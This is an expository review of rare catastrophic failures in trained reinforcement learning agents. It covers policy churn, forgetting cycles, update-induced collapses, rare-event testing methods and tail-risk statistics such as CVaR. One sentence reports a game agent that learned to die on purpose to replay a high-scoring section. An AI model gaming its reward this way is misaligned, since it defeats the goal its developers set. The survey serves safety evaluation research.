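| Failure probability | Average failures in memory | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
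| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

Once the failure rate p falls below about 1/B, a memory of B episodes tends to contain no failures. Training then has little evidence about them, and if the estimates drift towards the failure, p rises until failures enter the memory again. The failure rate should therefore hover around 1/B instead of falling to zero. Keeping it near one in a million this way would take a memory of about a million episodes.

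The model leaves out a good deal. A severe penalty may push p far below 1/B and so lengthen the quiet period. A failure stored in memory also affects the agent only when it is sampled for training. Saunders and colleagues' Space Invaders agent stored a million steps and drew 32 of them for each update, so a single fatal step would appear in about one update in 31,000. Their Pong agent had no replay buffer and trained on 20 steps of play at a time. Yet it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 83 episodes, so its parameters must have retained what it learned for much longer than it kept the data. For an agent like that, B has to stand for the number of episodes over which the learning lasts, which no one sets directly.

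*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that this drift is fast. A single update to a DQN-type agent on Atari games changed the highest-valued action in roughly a tenth of all states. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners was that a change of that size would take 1,000 updates. Late in training on Pong, after performance had stopped changing, each update still altered the chosen action in about 5% of states. Most of these changes must have been harmless, because the score held steady.

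The changes continued at a similar rate when Schaul and colleagues fixed the training data, and dropped sharply when they switched from deep learning to a linear function. They also recount an earlier experiment in which a good policy could become unstable and even collapse when it continued training only on data from a frozen copy of itself. As in the forgetting cycle, the data showed successful play but not the consequences of the policy's new mistakes. Suppressing the drift has a drawback, because the drift also helps the agent explore. In most games, performance collapsed when Schaul and colleagues removed both the drift and the agent's random actions.

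### Collapses one update away

A policy that performs well can be a single update away from one that performs badly. To measure this, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, took 600 checkpoints from simulated robot tasks, 200 for each of three algorithms. From each checkpoint they made 1,000 separate single updates, each using a different random batch of data, and recorded the return of each resulting policy. These 1,000 returns form the checkpoint's post-update return distribution. The policies and the simulator were deterministic and every run started from the same state, so any difference in return came from the update.

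A collapse meant a return below half of the most common value. For some checkpoints, roughly 10% of updates were followed by a collapse. Others with a similar average return hardly ever collapsed, so the average gave little indication of whether a checkpoint was prone to collapse.

Rahn and colleagues then compared successful and failing policies from the same checkpoint. Both collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing policy made a sudden misstep. Simulated walkers fell, which ended the episode. In the HalfCheetah running task, the agent got stuck but sometimes recovered.

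These are failure rates per update. A rate of 10% means one in ten possible next policies fails from the given starting state, which is far from rare. Even after 1,000 updates without a collapse, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three.

Within one training run, Rahn and colleagues could usually move in a straight line through parameter space from an unstable checkpoint to a stable one without passing through low returns, even when the two were 100,000 or more updates apart. Between checkpoints from different runs, the line often crossed regions of very poor return. They therefore built a filter that accepts an update only if the average of the worst returns one further update away does not fall by more than a set tolerance. After 40 steps, the filter had reduced the collapse rate more than ordinary training had.

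Jabs and colleagues tried the same filter with PPO, a widely used training algorithm. They also tested their own alternative, which has the agent predict the whole distribution of returns and penalises predictions with heavy tails. The table gives the standard deviation of the returns after an update.

| Task | PPO | With the filter | With the heavy-tail penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
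| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |

Both methods helped on three tasks but worsened results on HalfCheetah. A smaller spread also does not necessarily mean fewer extreme failures, because the standard deviation combines frequent small variations with rare large ones.

Tiny changes in parameters can matter this much because an agent's errors affect the situations it meets next. A deviation that grows by 1% a step is about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) worked out when such growth destroys the smooth relation between parameters and return. For tasks without an end, they use a discount factor γ, which makes each later step count for less. The return in these tasks can lose its gradient when nearby trajectories diverge faster than discounting shrinks their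 effect. With γ at 0.99, the threshold is growth of about 1% a step. In finite episodes with smooth physics, the return keeps a gradient, though it can be extremely steep.

### Weighing the explanations

Random action choice accounts for only about a quarter of the attempts in Pong, if the frozen policy was typical. Forgetting and a jagged relation between parameters and return are harder to tell apart, because both cause failures only through parameter updates, which a learning rate of zero stops.

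In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate an expert at simulated walking and running tasks. The imitation error fell smoothly, but the return swung sharply, even between consecutive updates, although the expert, the learner and the simulator were all deterministic. Forgetting could not be the cause, because all the training data came from the expert and the learner's own success could not remove failures from it. The swings persisted with unlimited fresh data, different network architectures and standard regularisation.

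Smaller updates and larger batches reduced the swings but slowed training. A running average of the parameters over many updates worked better. Block and colleagues explain this by picturing good parameters as a small plateau surrounded by cliffs. Noise in each batch keeps pushing the latest parameters over the edge, while their average stays near the middle.

How easily parameter changes break a successful policy depends partly on the training method. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how large a perturbation to such a policy's parameters must be before a threshold share of 64 altered copies can no longer do the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies, a method that scores many randomly altered copies of a policy during training, tolerated perturbations 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as those trained with PPO, depending on the threshold.

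None of this rules out forgetting as an explanation. Block and colleagues thought the swings were less pronounced when agents learn from their own experience, as the Atari agents did, and in a small informal trial they found that more varied training data reduced the swings. The fear model's success also supports this explanation, since its danger buffer keeps exactly the examples that a DQN loses. But extra replay did not help the DQN, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which the agent only needs reminders.

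The two explanations complement each other, because a small drift is enough to cause a failure in a jagged landscape, and nothing opposes the drift when the data contain no failures. The uneven failure rate across Uesato and colleagues' 50 humanoid checkpoints is consistent with either explanation. To distinguish between them, researchers could train identical agents, keep every failure in the memory of some, average the parameters of others, and count the failures in each group. None of these studies made that comparison.

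### Signs of the cycle in language models

Researchers have published few measurements of this pattern in language models trained with reinforcement learning, and none of the studies described here counts rare severe failures. The closest concerns ordinary wrong answers. A common training method, GRPO, has a model answer each problem several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. When every answer is correct, none scores above the average, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. Similarly, as a DQN succeeds more often, failures disappear from the memory it learns from.

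Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on problems that combine images and text. Its validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of previously solved problems that it got wrong kept rising. They also retested the model on training problems for which every sampled answer had been correct. In 269 of 1,275 retests (21%), some of the new answers were wrong.

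Part of that 21% must be chance. A model with a constant 90% chance of solving a problem will get all eight answers right 43% of the time, and will then usually make a mistake in the next eight even though it hasn't changed. Qin and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled comparison. Starting from one checkpoint, they had the model review the same mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. The longer the delay, the less the model retained compared with immediate review.

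Qin and colleagues put mastered problems back into training at regular intervals, so that about 2% of the training problems were reviews. This cut the number of lost problems from roughly 190 to 155 and raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 60.3% to 64.1%. Replay had not helped Lipton and colleagues' DQN, whose stored catastrophes contained only old mistakes. Qin and colleagues had the current model answer the problems again, which could reveal new ones.

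Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that long training on hard problems could make language models forget easy ones. They reproduced the effect with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They pre-trained it on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then continued training mainly on the rare digits. The share of test images that the classifier could identify within several attempts rose at first, then fell as its errors on the common digits increased.

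In other late failures of language-model training, the whole run collapses. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a model trained to use a search tool. The probability of correct responses declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward still rose. That probability then dropped sharply, and training broke down. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists a similar pattern, with sudden collapse after about 80 stable steps, and recommends reducing the learning rate over time. Such collapses eventually show up in the average score, so a developer can discard the run or return to an earlier checkpoint.

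Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a tool-using agent showed signs of instability while the average reward, the loss and the other usual measures stayed stable. The trained model and a reference model gave different probabilities to the same text, and after tool calls the 95th percentile of these differences grew steadily. Constraining the tools' outputs suppressed the growth. However, one case in 20 lies above the 95th percentile, which is not especially rare, and a large shift in probability need not make the agent do anything harmful.

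## Finding and measuring a trained agent's rare failures, from 2018

A developer choosing which checkpoint to release wants the one that fails least often, but ordinary testing can't identify it once failures become rare. From 2018, researchers adapted rare-event statistical methods to test trained agents. They worked mostly in simulation, where an evaluator can start a test from any situation and repeat it as often as the budget allows.

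Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated driver, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell. Both were already fairly reliable. Training on sharper turns than those on the test tracks had cut the driver's failure rate about twentyfold, and demonstrations from another agent had cut the humanoid's about fourfold.

Uesato and colleagues tested five humanoid agents, each trained for a little under 300,000 episodes. The median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need to run about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the agent's entire training. Developers usually run far fewer episodes in testing than in training, so they would probably see no falls.

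### Learning from weaker checkpoints

Uesato and colleagues wanted a predictor f(x) that estimates the chance of failure from a starting state x and takes almost no time to compute, so that they could avoid spending episodes on easy starts. If they trained it by running the finished agent and recording what happened, a million episodes would supply only about nine examples of failure, because the agent fell once in 110,000 episodes.

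Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on records of episodes from earlier checkpoints, which failed far more often. The training run had already produced these records. Each record gave the starting state, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions, and whether the episode ended in failure. The researchers left out records from the beginning of training, when the agent failed very frequently.

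For driving, the predictor was a small neural network. Failures were scarcer for the humanoid, so its predictor averaged the outcomes of the 32 most similar starting states in the records, giving closer matches more weight. If no recorded state was similar, it tended to return a higher failure probability, which made unfamiliar starting states more likely to be tested.

To find a failure of the humanoid, the search drew 10,000 random starting states and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. It repeated this with 10,000 new states each time until the agent fell. With a perfect predictor, the quickest search would run the riskiest start repeatedly. Drawing new candidates each time keeps the search from getting stuck on a start that the predictor wrongly rates as risky.

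### How often to sample the risky cases

Estimating the failure probability takes more than finding a failure. With importance sampling, an evaluator also has to decide how much more often than normal to draw the risky starts.

Let p(x) again be the natural probability of a start and q(x) the probability with which the evaluator draws it, so that each failure has a weight of p(x)/q(x). The estimate is correct on average for any q that covers all the failures, and the best q is the one that makes the average squared contribution of an episode as small as possible. That average is

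Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x))² · f(x) = Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x).

Shifting a little sampling probability from one start to another stops helping when p(x)² f(x) / q(x)² is the same for every start. The best density is therefore

q(x) ∝ p(x) √f(x).

If every start either always fails or never does, then √f equals f, and the rule is to draw the failing starts in their natural proportions. When outcomes are random, the square root means that a start that fails 100 times as often as another should get only 10 times as many extra draws.

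Suppose that 0.1% of starts fail 1% of the time and the rest never fail. The overall failure probability is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, and naive sampling has a variance of about 10^-5 per episode. If the evaluator samples only the hard starts and gives each failure a weight of 0.001, the variance per episode falls a thousandfold, to about 0.001² × 0.01, or 10^-8. For a relative standard error of 10%, the evaluator then needs about 10,000 episodes instead of 10 million. The number of episodes can't go much lower, because the evaluator still needs to see about 100 failures and even a hard start succeeds 99 times in 100.

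If the example also includes a group of milder starts, 10% of the total, that fail once in 10,000 times, the two groups produce equally many failures in natural use. The square-root rule gives the mild group ten times as many episodes as the hard group, and reaches the same precision with 40% fewer episodes than an even split. With an even split, one failure in the mild group would count 100 times as much as one in the hard group, so the estimate would depend on a few heavily weighted failures.

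Uesato and colleagues drew a start x at random, kept it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted risk of failure, and ran the agent only from the starts they kept. They counted each failure as 1/√f(x), divided the total by the number of episodes, and multiplied the result by the average of √f(x) over a large random sample of starts. Computing that average required no further episodes. Multiplying every prediction by the same constant does not change the result, so only the relative risks matter. Errors in them make the estimate less precise but leave it correct on average, as long as no prediction is zero.

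### What the predictor saved

The table gives medians over five agents for finding a failure, and the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| | Random testing | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Finding a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
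| Estimating the probability, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimating the probability, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

Random testing took 77 hours on average to find one fall by the humanoid. Testing with the predictor took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, beginning with the most recent. It needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the humanoid. It found none in one of the five humanoid agents and did not work at all for driving. Those agents had learned to handle the starting conditions that had made them fail earlier, but they still failed on others.

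The reduction in episodes is much smaller for estimation than for search, because a search can stop at the first failure but an estimate must cover every kind of failure in the right proportion. Accuracy to within a factor of three is also a modest target. The humanoid would fall only about five times in 510,000 random episodes.

To check the estimates, Uesato and colleagues measured the true rates with 5 million random episodes of driving and 20 million of the humanoid. This check is good evidence that the predictor had not overlooked a large class of failures in these two tasks. But such a check is possible only when failures are common enough for random testing to measure, and an evaluator then needs the predictor much less.

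### Choosing among 50 checkpoints

The comparison of 50 humanoid checkpoints shows how useful this is to a developer. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, about 10,000 per checkpoint, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the evaluator could only pick one of those at random.

In an earlier version of the study, Uesato and colleagues give the failure rates of the checkpoints chosen by each method. The median checkpoint chosen by random testing failed once in 30,000 episodes, the median chosen with the predictor once in 100,000, and the last checkpoint once in 50,000. Keeping the last checkpoint would therefore have been better than choosing by random testing, but its failure rate was twice that of the median checkpoint chosen with the predictor.

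Uesato and colleagues ran 160,000 random episodes for each of the 50 checkpoints to obtain reference failure rates, which took 231 days of processor time. Some of the rise and fall in reliability over training must be chance, because a checkpoint that fails once in 50,000 episodes would fail only about three times in 160,000. Two checkpoints never failed, but by the rule of three their true failure rates could still be as high as one in 53,000, so the order of the best few is uncertain. The predictor's advantage over random testing is better established, because in five repetitions every checkpoint chosen using the predictor was more reliable than every checkpoint chosen by random testing.

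### When the strong agent fails in new ways

The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the failure probability is the start's difficulty multiplied by the agent's unreliability. If weak checkpoints fail 1,000 times as often as the final one, they provide 1,000 times as many examples of difficult starts. The predictor's estimate of the final agent's unreliability may be badly wrong, but this error is the same for every start and cancels out.

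The assumption is likely to hold when late failures are old ones coming back, as in the forgetting cycle. It is less likely to hold when an agent discovers a new behaviour late in training, such as the Road Runner agent's dying on purpose to replay a high-scoring part of the level.

Suppose half of the final agent's failures come from starts where the predictor puts the chance of failure at one in 100, and half from starts where it puts the chance at one in a million. The estimator keeps one in 10 starts of the first kind and one in 1,000 of the second. A test of ordinary length will probably include failures only from the first kind, and its estimate will be about half the true rate. If all the failures come from the second kind, the estimate may well be zero.

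Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the estimator and using the random-testing result whenever it includes several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. It protects against fairly common failures that the estimator misses, but not against those that random testing would also miss.

*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, by Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, provides some evidence that different agents share weaknesses. The agents had to find a goal in three-dimensional mazes, which they saw from a first-person view. Such agents had reached human-level average performance on randomly generated mazes. Ruderman and colleagues searched for the layouts on which an agent did worst, and found surprisingly simple mazes in which it never reached the goal. The failures carried over to other agents, including some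 with a very different network architecture.

The carry-over makes it more plausible that one agent's failures can guide the testing of another. The mazes do not show how likely an agent is to fail, because the search for the worst layout does not account for how often a random generator would produce it. An agent could fail on every maze the search found but on only one in a million random mazes.

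### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting does not need weaker agents. Kahn and Harris introduced it in 1951 to estimate how many particles pass through a barrier, and *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied it to neural networks. The method requires a score that measures how close each input came to causing a failure, such as one based on the smallest distance between two cars. Here, a score of zero or more means that the failure happened.

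Suppose the failure probability is one in a million. The evaluator draws 10,000 inputs at random, scores them, and notes the score that separates the top 1,000 from the rest. This score is the first level, and a random input has a 0.1 chance of reaching it. The evaluator discards the other 9,000 inputs and copies the top 1,000 until there are 10,000 again.

Many of these are now duplicates, so the evaluator makes a long series of small random changes to each copy. It rejects any change that would take the input below the level, and some changes that would make the input less probable, to preserve the natural frequencies. After enough changes, the 10,000 copies amount to a new random sample of the inputs that reach the first level.

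The top tenth of the new sample sets the second level, which an input at the first level has a 0.1 chance of reaching. After six such steps the level arrives at zero, and the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10^-6.

No step involves an event rarer than one in ten. In the last step, more than a tenth of the inputs usually reach zero, the failure level, so the evaluator multiplies by the actual share that failed instead of by one tenth. If the failure is impossible, the levels never reach zero, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report a probability of zero.

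Each step has a relative standard error of 3% with 10,000 inputs, and the errors of six steps combine to about 7%, which naive sampling has to match. Most of the computation goes to the small changes, since the evaluator must run the system again after each one. The table assumes that each input gets 1,000 changes between steps, as in Webb and colleagues' main experiment, and that this is enough to make the copies independent.

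| Failure probability | Steps | Relative standard error | Runs with splitting | Runs with naive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 5% | 20 million | 370,000 |
| 1 in a million | 6 | 7% | 50 million | 185 million |
| 1 in a billion | 9 | 9% | 80 million | 123 billion |

Splitting is wasteful for common failures, moderately useful at one in a million, and indispensable at one in a billion. Making a failure ten times rarer adds one step to splitting but means naive sampling needs ten times as many runs. Making fewer changes per input would move the break-even point. With 100 changes per input, the middle row would need only 5 million runs, but the copies might stay too similar and distort the estimate.

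Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that judged whether two cars would collide. Other researchers had specified 500 properties for it, and formal proofs had shown that the network could violate 172 of them. Splitting found violations of all 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Naive sampling, with 10 billion random inputs per property, missed 8 of the 172. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with naive sampling.

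They also followed an image classifier through 100 rounds of training aimed only at making it resist small changes to the image. Its resistance to medium-sized changes improved, but its resistance to the largest ones began to decline after about 20 rounds. As with the humanoid checkpoints, a developer who assumed that more training meant fewer failures would have picked the wrong version.

Splitting could not easily have replaced the predictor in Uesato and colleagues' humanoid task, because they recorded only whether the agent fell. Splitting needs intermediate levels, and their record did not distinguish a near fall from a steady stance. Their method instead used weaker agents as the intermediate steps.

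Even with a graded score, the small random changes must be able to reach the failures. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, found that they could not do so reliably in MountainCar, a simple task in which a car must climb out of a valley. The starts that led to failure formed a thin, irregular region, and splitting produced larger errors on this task than naive sampling with the same number of runs.

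Sinha and colleagues developed a method that handles such shapes better. It replaces the hard cut-off at each level with a penalty that grows from step to step, and uses the slope of the safety score to steer inputs towards failure. It also trains a neural network to map the sampled region onto a simpler one that random changes can explore more easily. Their results are in the table, converted into typical errors as a percentage of the true probability. On a given task, each method was allowed the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000.

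| Task | Failure probability | Naive sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a rocket in gusts | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| MountainCar | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing agent A | about 2.5 in 100,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent B | about 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The two racing agents had almost the same average score, 903 for A and 899 for B, with standard deviations of nearly 50. But A failed, meaning it scored 150 or less, about two and a half times as often as B. Two million random races per agent, at up to a minute per race, were enough to show the difference, with roughly 50 failures for A and 19 for B. With 100,000 races per agent, naive sampling would produce on average only two or three failures for A and one for B, too few to tell the agents apart.

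### Crash rates in simulated traffic

Driving was an obvious use for these methods, because road testing is slow and each failure can injure someone. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), the car under test shares a simulated highway with five others, all driven by a model trained on recordings of American highway traffic. The score is the shortest time to collision at any point in the simulation, so a crash that the tested car could not have avoided counts as much as one it caused.

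O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, an adaptive form of importance sampling. It simulates a batch of random traffic situations, selects the most dangerous few per cent, and shifts the sampling distribution towards them. After many batches, the evaluator draws test cases from the shifted distribution and weights the results. In their experiments, the distribution shifted towards situations in which other vehicles boxed in the tested car and those behind it drove 20% faster.

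The shifted distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as naive sampling, but learning the distribution also takes simulations, which reduces the gain. In one experiment, on an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, learning the distribution took 500,000 simulations, and another 100,000 then gave an estimate with a standard error of 45%. Using all 600,000 for naive sampling would have given a similar or better estimate. The method is more efficient than naive sampling if the evaluator reuses the distribution or can learn it from few simulations. For a camera-based driving system, 20,000 simulations were enough to learn a distribution that produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events.

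In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system. They combined splitting with a generative model that learned to produce the kinds of failure splitting had found. OpenPilot crashed or came within a tenth of a second of a collision about once in 10,000 simulations, or once in 1,250 miles. For the most dangerous events, naive sampling would have needed about a hundred times as many simulations for the same precision, even counting those used for splitting. For events more common than one in 1,000, naive sampling did better than splitting, as expected from the arithmetic above.

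The failures mostly involved rain or direct sunlight on the camera. In one simulation, the sun blinded the vision system, which correctly assigned high uncertainty to its estimate of the position of the car ahead. The planning software used the average estimated position without allowing enough for the uncertainty, and accelerated into the other car. Neither component had failed badly by itself, so testing them separately would probably have missed the problem.

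Feng, Sun and colleagues reported much larger savings in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained the surrounding vehicles with reinforcement learning to make dangerous manoeuvres at well-chosen moments and otherwise drive normally. Ordinary training failed because hardly any moments in traffic are dangerous, so they trained only on the dangerous ones, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of all time steps.

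On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in 6 million episodes of normal traffic, each 400 metres long. Among the trained vehicles, it crashed about once in 310 episodes. After weighting the crashes to correct for this higher rate, Feng and colleagues needed an average of 91,000 episodes. Normal traffic required 190 million, about 2,100 times as many, for the same precision.

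Crashes were about 20,000 times more frequent in the test, but the saving was only a tenth of what the crash rate alone would suggest, because the crashes had different weights. With equal weights, about 9,000 episodes would have been enough. Feng and colleagues also found that the training could go wrong without any obvious sign. When the surrounding vehicles learned from data collected with their own changing behaviour, crashes became more common during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. Collecting the data while their behaviour was fixed corrected this.

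The trained vehicles also worked against a different driving system without further training, and reduced the testing needed by a factor of about 1,000. As with the mazes, the two systems seem to have had many of the same weaknesses. Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks and had it react to virtual traffic, so the test included its actual steering and brakes.

A search for the worst situations may return some that no agent could survive. Uesato and colleagues avoided this by taking the humanoid's starting poses from successful runs of another agent. AIProbe, the tool described in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors* (2025), gives each task to a planner as well as to the agent. It attributes the agent's failure to the agent if the planner finds a safe plan, and to the task if not.

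In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) criticise searches guided by the agent's reward. A well-trained agent earns a high reward in nearly all ordinary conditions, so the reward gives little indication of where it might fail, a problem testers still faced eight years after the humanoid experiments. They propose a search based on failures instead.

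### The realism of the simulator

All of these estimates are failure rates in simulation. Suppose that nearly all crashes begin with a particular way of cutting in, and that real drivers do this ten times as often as simulated ones. The estimated crash rate will then be about ten times too low. Running more simulations or using a better sampling method will narrow the margin of error but won't correct this underestimate.

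A controller formally proven to succeed can still fail when conditions differ slightly from those the proof assumes. Sinha and colleagues tested a MountainCar controller with a formal proof that it would succeed from every starting position in a given range, provided the car began at rest. When they gave the car a tiny random initial speed, the controller failed 1.6 times in 100,000.

Simulation can also overestimate the risk of a crash. The simulator that Norden and colleagues used had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot have, and it left out the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention, so real cars might have avoided some of the simulated crashes. Norden and colleagues still regarded road testing as the gold standard, but thought it best used to confirm the evidence from simulation. The test-track experiments by Feng and colleagues reduce the uncertainty about how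 the car behaves, but a model still determined how the surrounding traffic behaved.

An inaccurate simulator does less harm when the aim is to find failures than when it is to estimate how often they happen. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that their method can still identify dangerous situations when the traffic model is somewhat wrong. An engineer can reproduce such a situation on a test track and repair the fault without knowing its exact probability. Deciding whether the car is safe enough to release does depend on that probability, so the evaluator needs evidence about real traffic. A large fleet's road record could show whether the simulator gets the rate of minor crashes right, but a simulator that does could still be wrong about the rarest and most severe ones.

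## Reporting the worst outcomes as well as the mean

Averages alone would not have distinguished Sinha and colleagues' two racing agents, although one failed far more often than the other. Other statistics describe the worst outcomes in a distribution, but they differ in how they treat an outcome that is both rare and severe.

### Quantiles, CVaR and maximum loss

Suppose an agent's return is 100 with probability 0.999 and -1,000 otherwise. Its mean return is 98.9.

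The 5% quantile is the smallest return r such that at least 5% of episodes return r or less. Only 0.1% of this agent's episodes return less than 100, so its 5% quantile is 100. It would still be 100 if the agent lost a billion points in each failure, because the quantile doesn't depend on how far below it the worst returns fall.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within the worst share. In 100,000 episodes, the worst 5,000 would contain about 100 failures and 4,900 successes, so the worst-5% average is

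(100 × (-1,000) + 4,900 × 100) / 5,000 = 78.

The maximum loss is the largest loss that can occur, however improbable. Here it is 1,000, and it would still be 1,000 if the agent failed only once in a billion episodes.

| Measure | Fails once in 1,000 | Fails once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.9 | 99.89 |
| 5% quantile | 100 | 100 |
| Worst-5% average | 78 | 97.8 |
| Worst-1% average | -10 | 89 |
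| Worst-0.1% average | -1,000 | -10 |
| Worst possible return | -1,000 | -1,000 |

The usual formula for CVaR needs care when many outcomes are equal. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the quantile. That works when returns vary continuously, but in the example every return is at or below the quantile of 100, so the formula averages all the episodes and gives 98.9. To get 78, an evaluator must count only enough of the tied returns to fill the worst 5%. The problem is common because pass-or-fail scores consist entirely of ties.

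Papers also differ in how they define the level. Chan and colleagues count from the bottom of the returns, so a level of 0.05 means the worst 5%. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) uses losses, so lower values are better, and counts from the other end, so a level of 0.9 means the hardest 10% of tasks.

In the example, the worst-5% average is 22 points below 100 and the mean is 1.1 points below, a ratio of 20 to 1 that holds for any failure probability below 5%. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives the general rule that if returns below the best one are rarer than the share of worst outcomes being averaged, CVaR moves exactly with the mean. In that case, switching from the mean to the worst-5% average makes failures easier to notice but adds no information. When the share is smaller than the failure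 probability, the average is -1,000 regardless of how often the agent fails.

### Why small shares are hard to estimate

To estimate CVaR from a test, an evaluator sorts the returns and averages the lowest ones. With 1,000 episodes, the worst 5% is 50 episodes, the worst 1% is 10, and the worst 0.1% is 1.

About 37% of such tests of the example agent would contain no failures, and every measure would then be 100. One failure would give a worst-5% average of 78, and two would give 56. The standard error is 22 points for the worst-5% average and 110 for the worst-1% average, compared with 1.1 for the mean. The estimated worst-0.1% average would be 100, or -1,000 if the test included any failures.

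For returns that vary smoothly, the error depends mainly on the number of episodes in the worst share. Making that share ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many episodes for the same precision, or more if outcomes become more spread out towards the extreme. The worst return seen in a test is even harder to interpret. This agent has a 9.5% chance of getting a return of -1,000 at least once in 100 episodes and a 95% chance in 3,000, so a longer test will usually make it look worse.

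*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on approving business agents for deployment, notes that a CVaR estimate at the 0.99 level rests mainly on the worst 1% of sampled outcomes. It requires evaluators to fix the loss function, the tail level and the acceptable risk before they see the results, so that they can't try several tail levels and publish the most flattering result. It also requires them to use a confidence bound instead of the estimate alone.

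Cost limits how many episodes can be run with language models, because one run of a workflow may take several model calls. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* therefore proposes spending more of the budget on steps whose possible results vary a lot in ways that would change the estimated severity of the worst runs.

### Reporting in reinforcement learning

Reporting standards in reinforcement learning developed mainly in response to a different problem, the variation between training runs. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times with identical settings but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recounts that the two groups' average learning curves seemed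 to come from different distributions. All the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, so some published improvements could have been due to luck.

Chan and colleagues proposed measuring spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and risk with CVaR.

| Source of variation | Spread | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over time within one training run | Interquartile range of the changes in performance | CVaR of the drop between evaluations, and of the drop from the best performance so far |
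| Between training runs | Interquartile range across runs | CVaR of the runs' final performance |
| Between episodes of one fixed policy | Interquartile range across episodes | CVaR across episodes |

Chan and colleagues applied these measures to five algorithms on simulated control tasks and to four variants of the DQN on 60 Atari games. The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. To combine tasks with different scoring scales, they converted the results to rankings. These show which of two algorithms has worse bad outcomes, but not how much worse. Researchers still use the measures. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), for example, applies CVaR to repeated episodes of each trained policy.

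The most influential advice since then has favoured summaries that leave out extreme scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games. They found that the usual summary, the median score across games, needed roughly 50 to 100 runs to compare algorithms reliably, while most researchers could manage only three to ten. They recommended reporting intervals instead of single numbers, and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.

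A few extreme scores can dominate an ordinary mean. On a scale where 1 is human level, two algorithms scored above 50 on a single game, which raised their averages without showing much about how they did on the other games. The median can be too insensitive, since an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. The interquartile mean resists outliers, reflects more of the scores than the median, and requires fewer runs to detect a given improvement.

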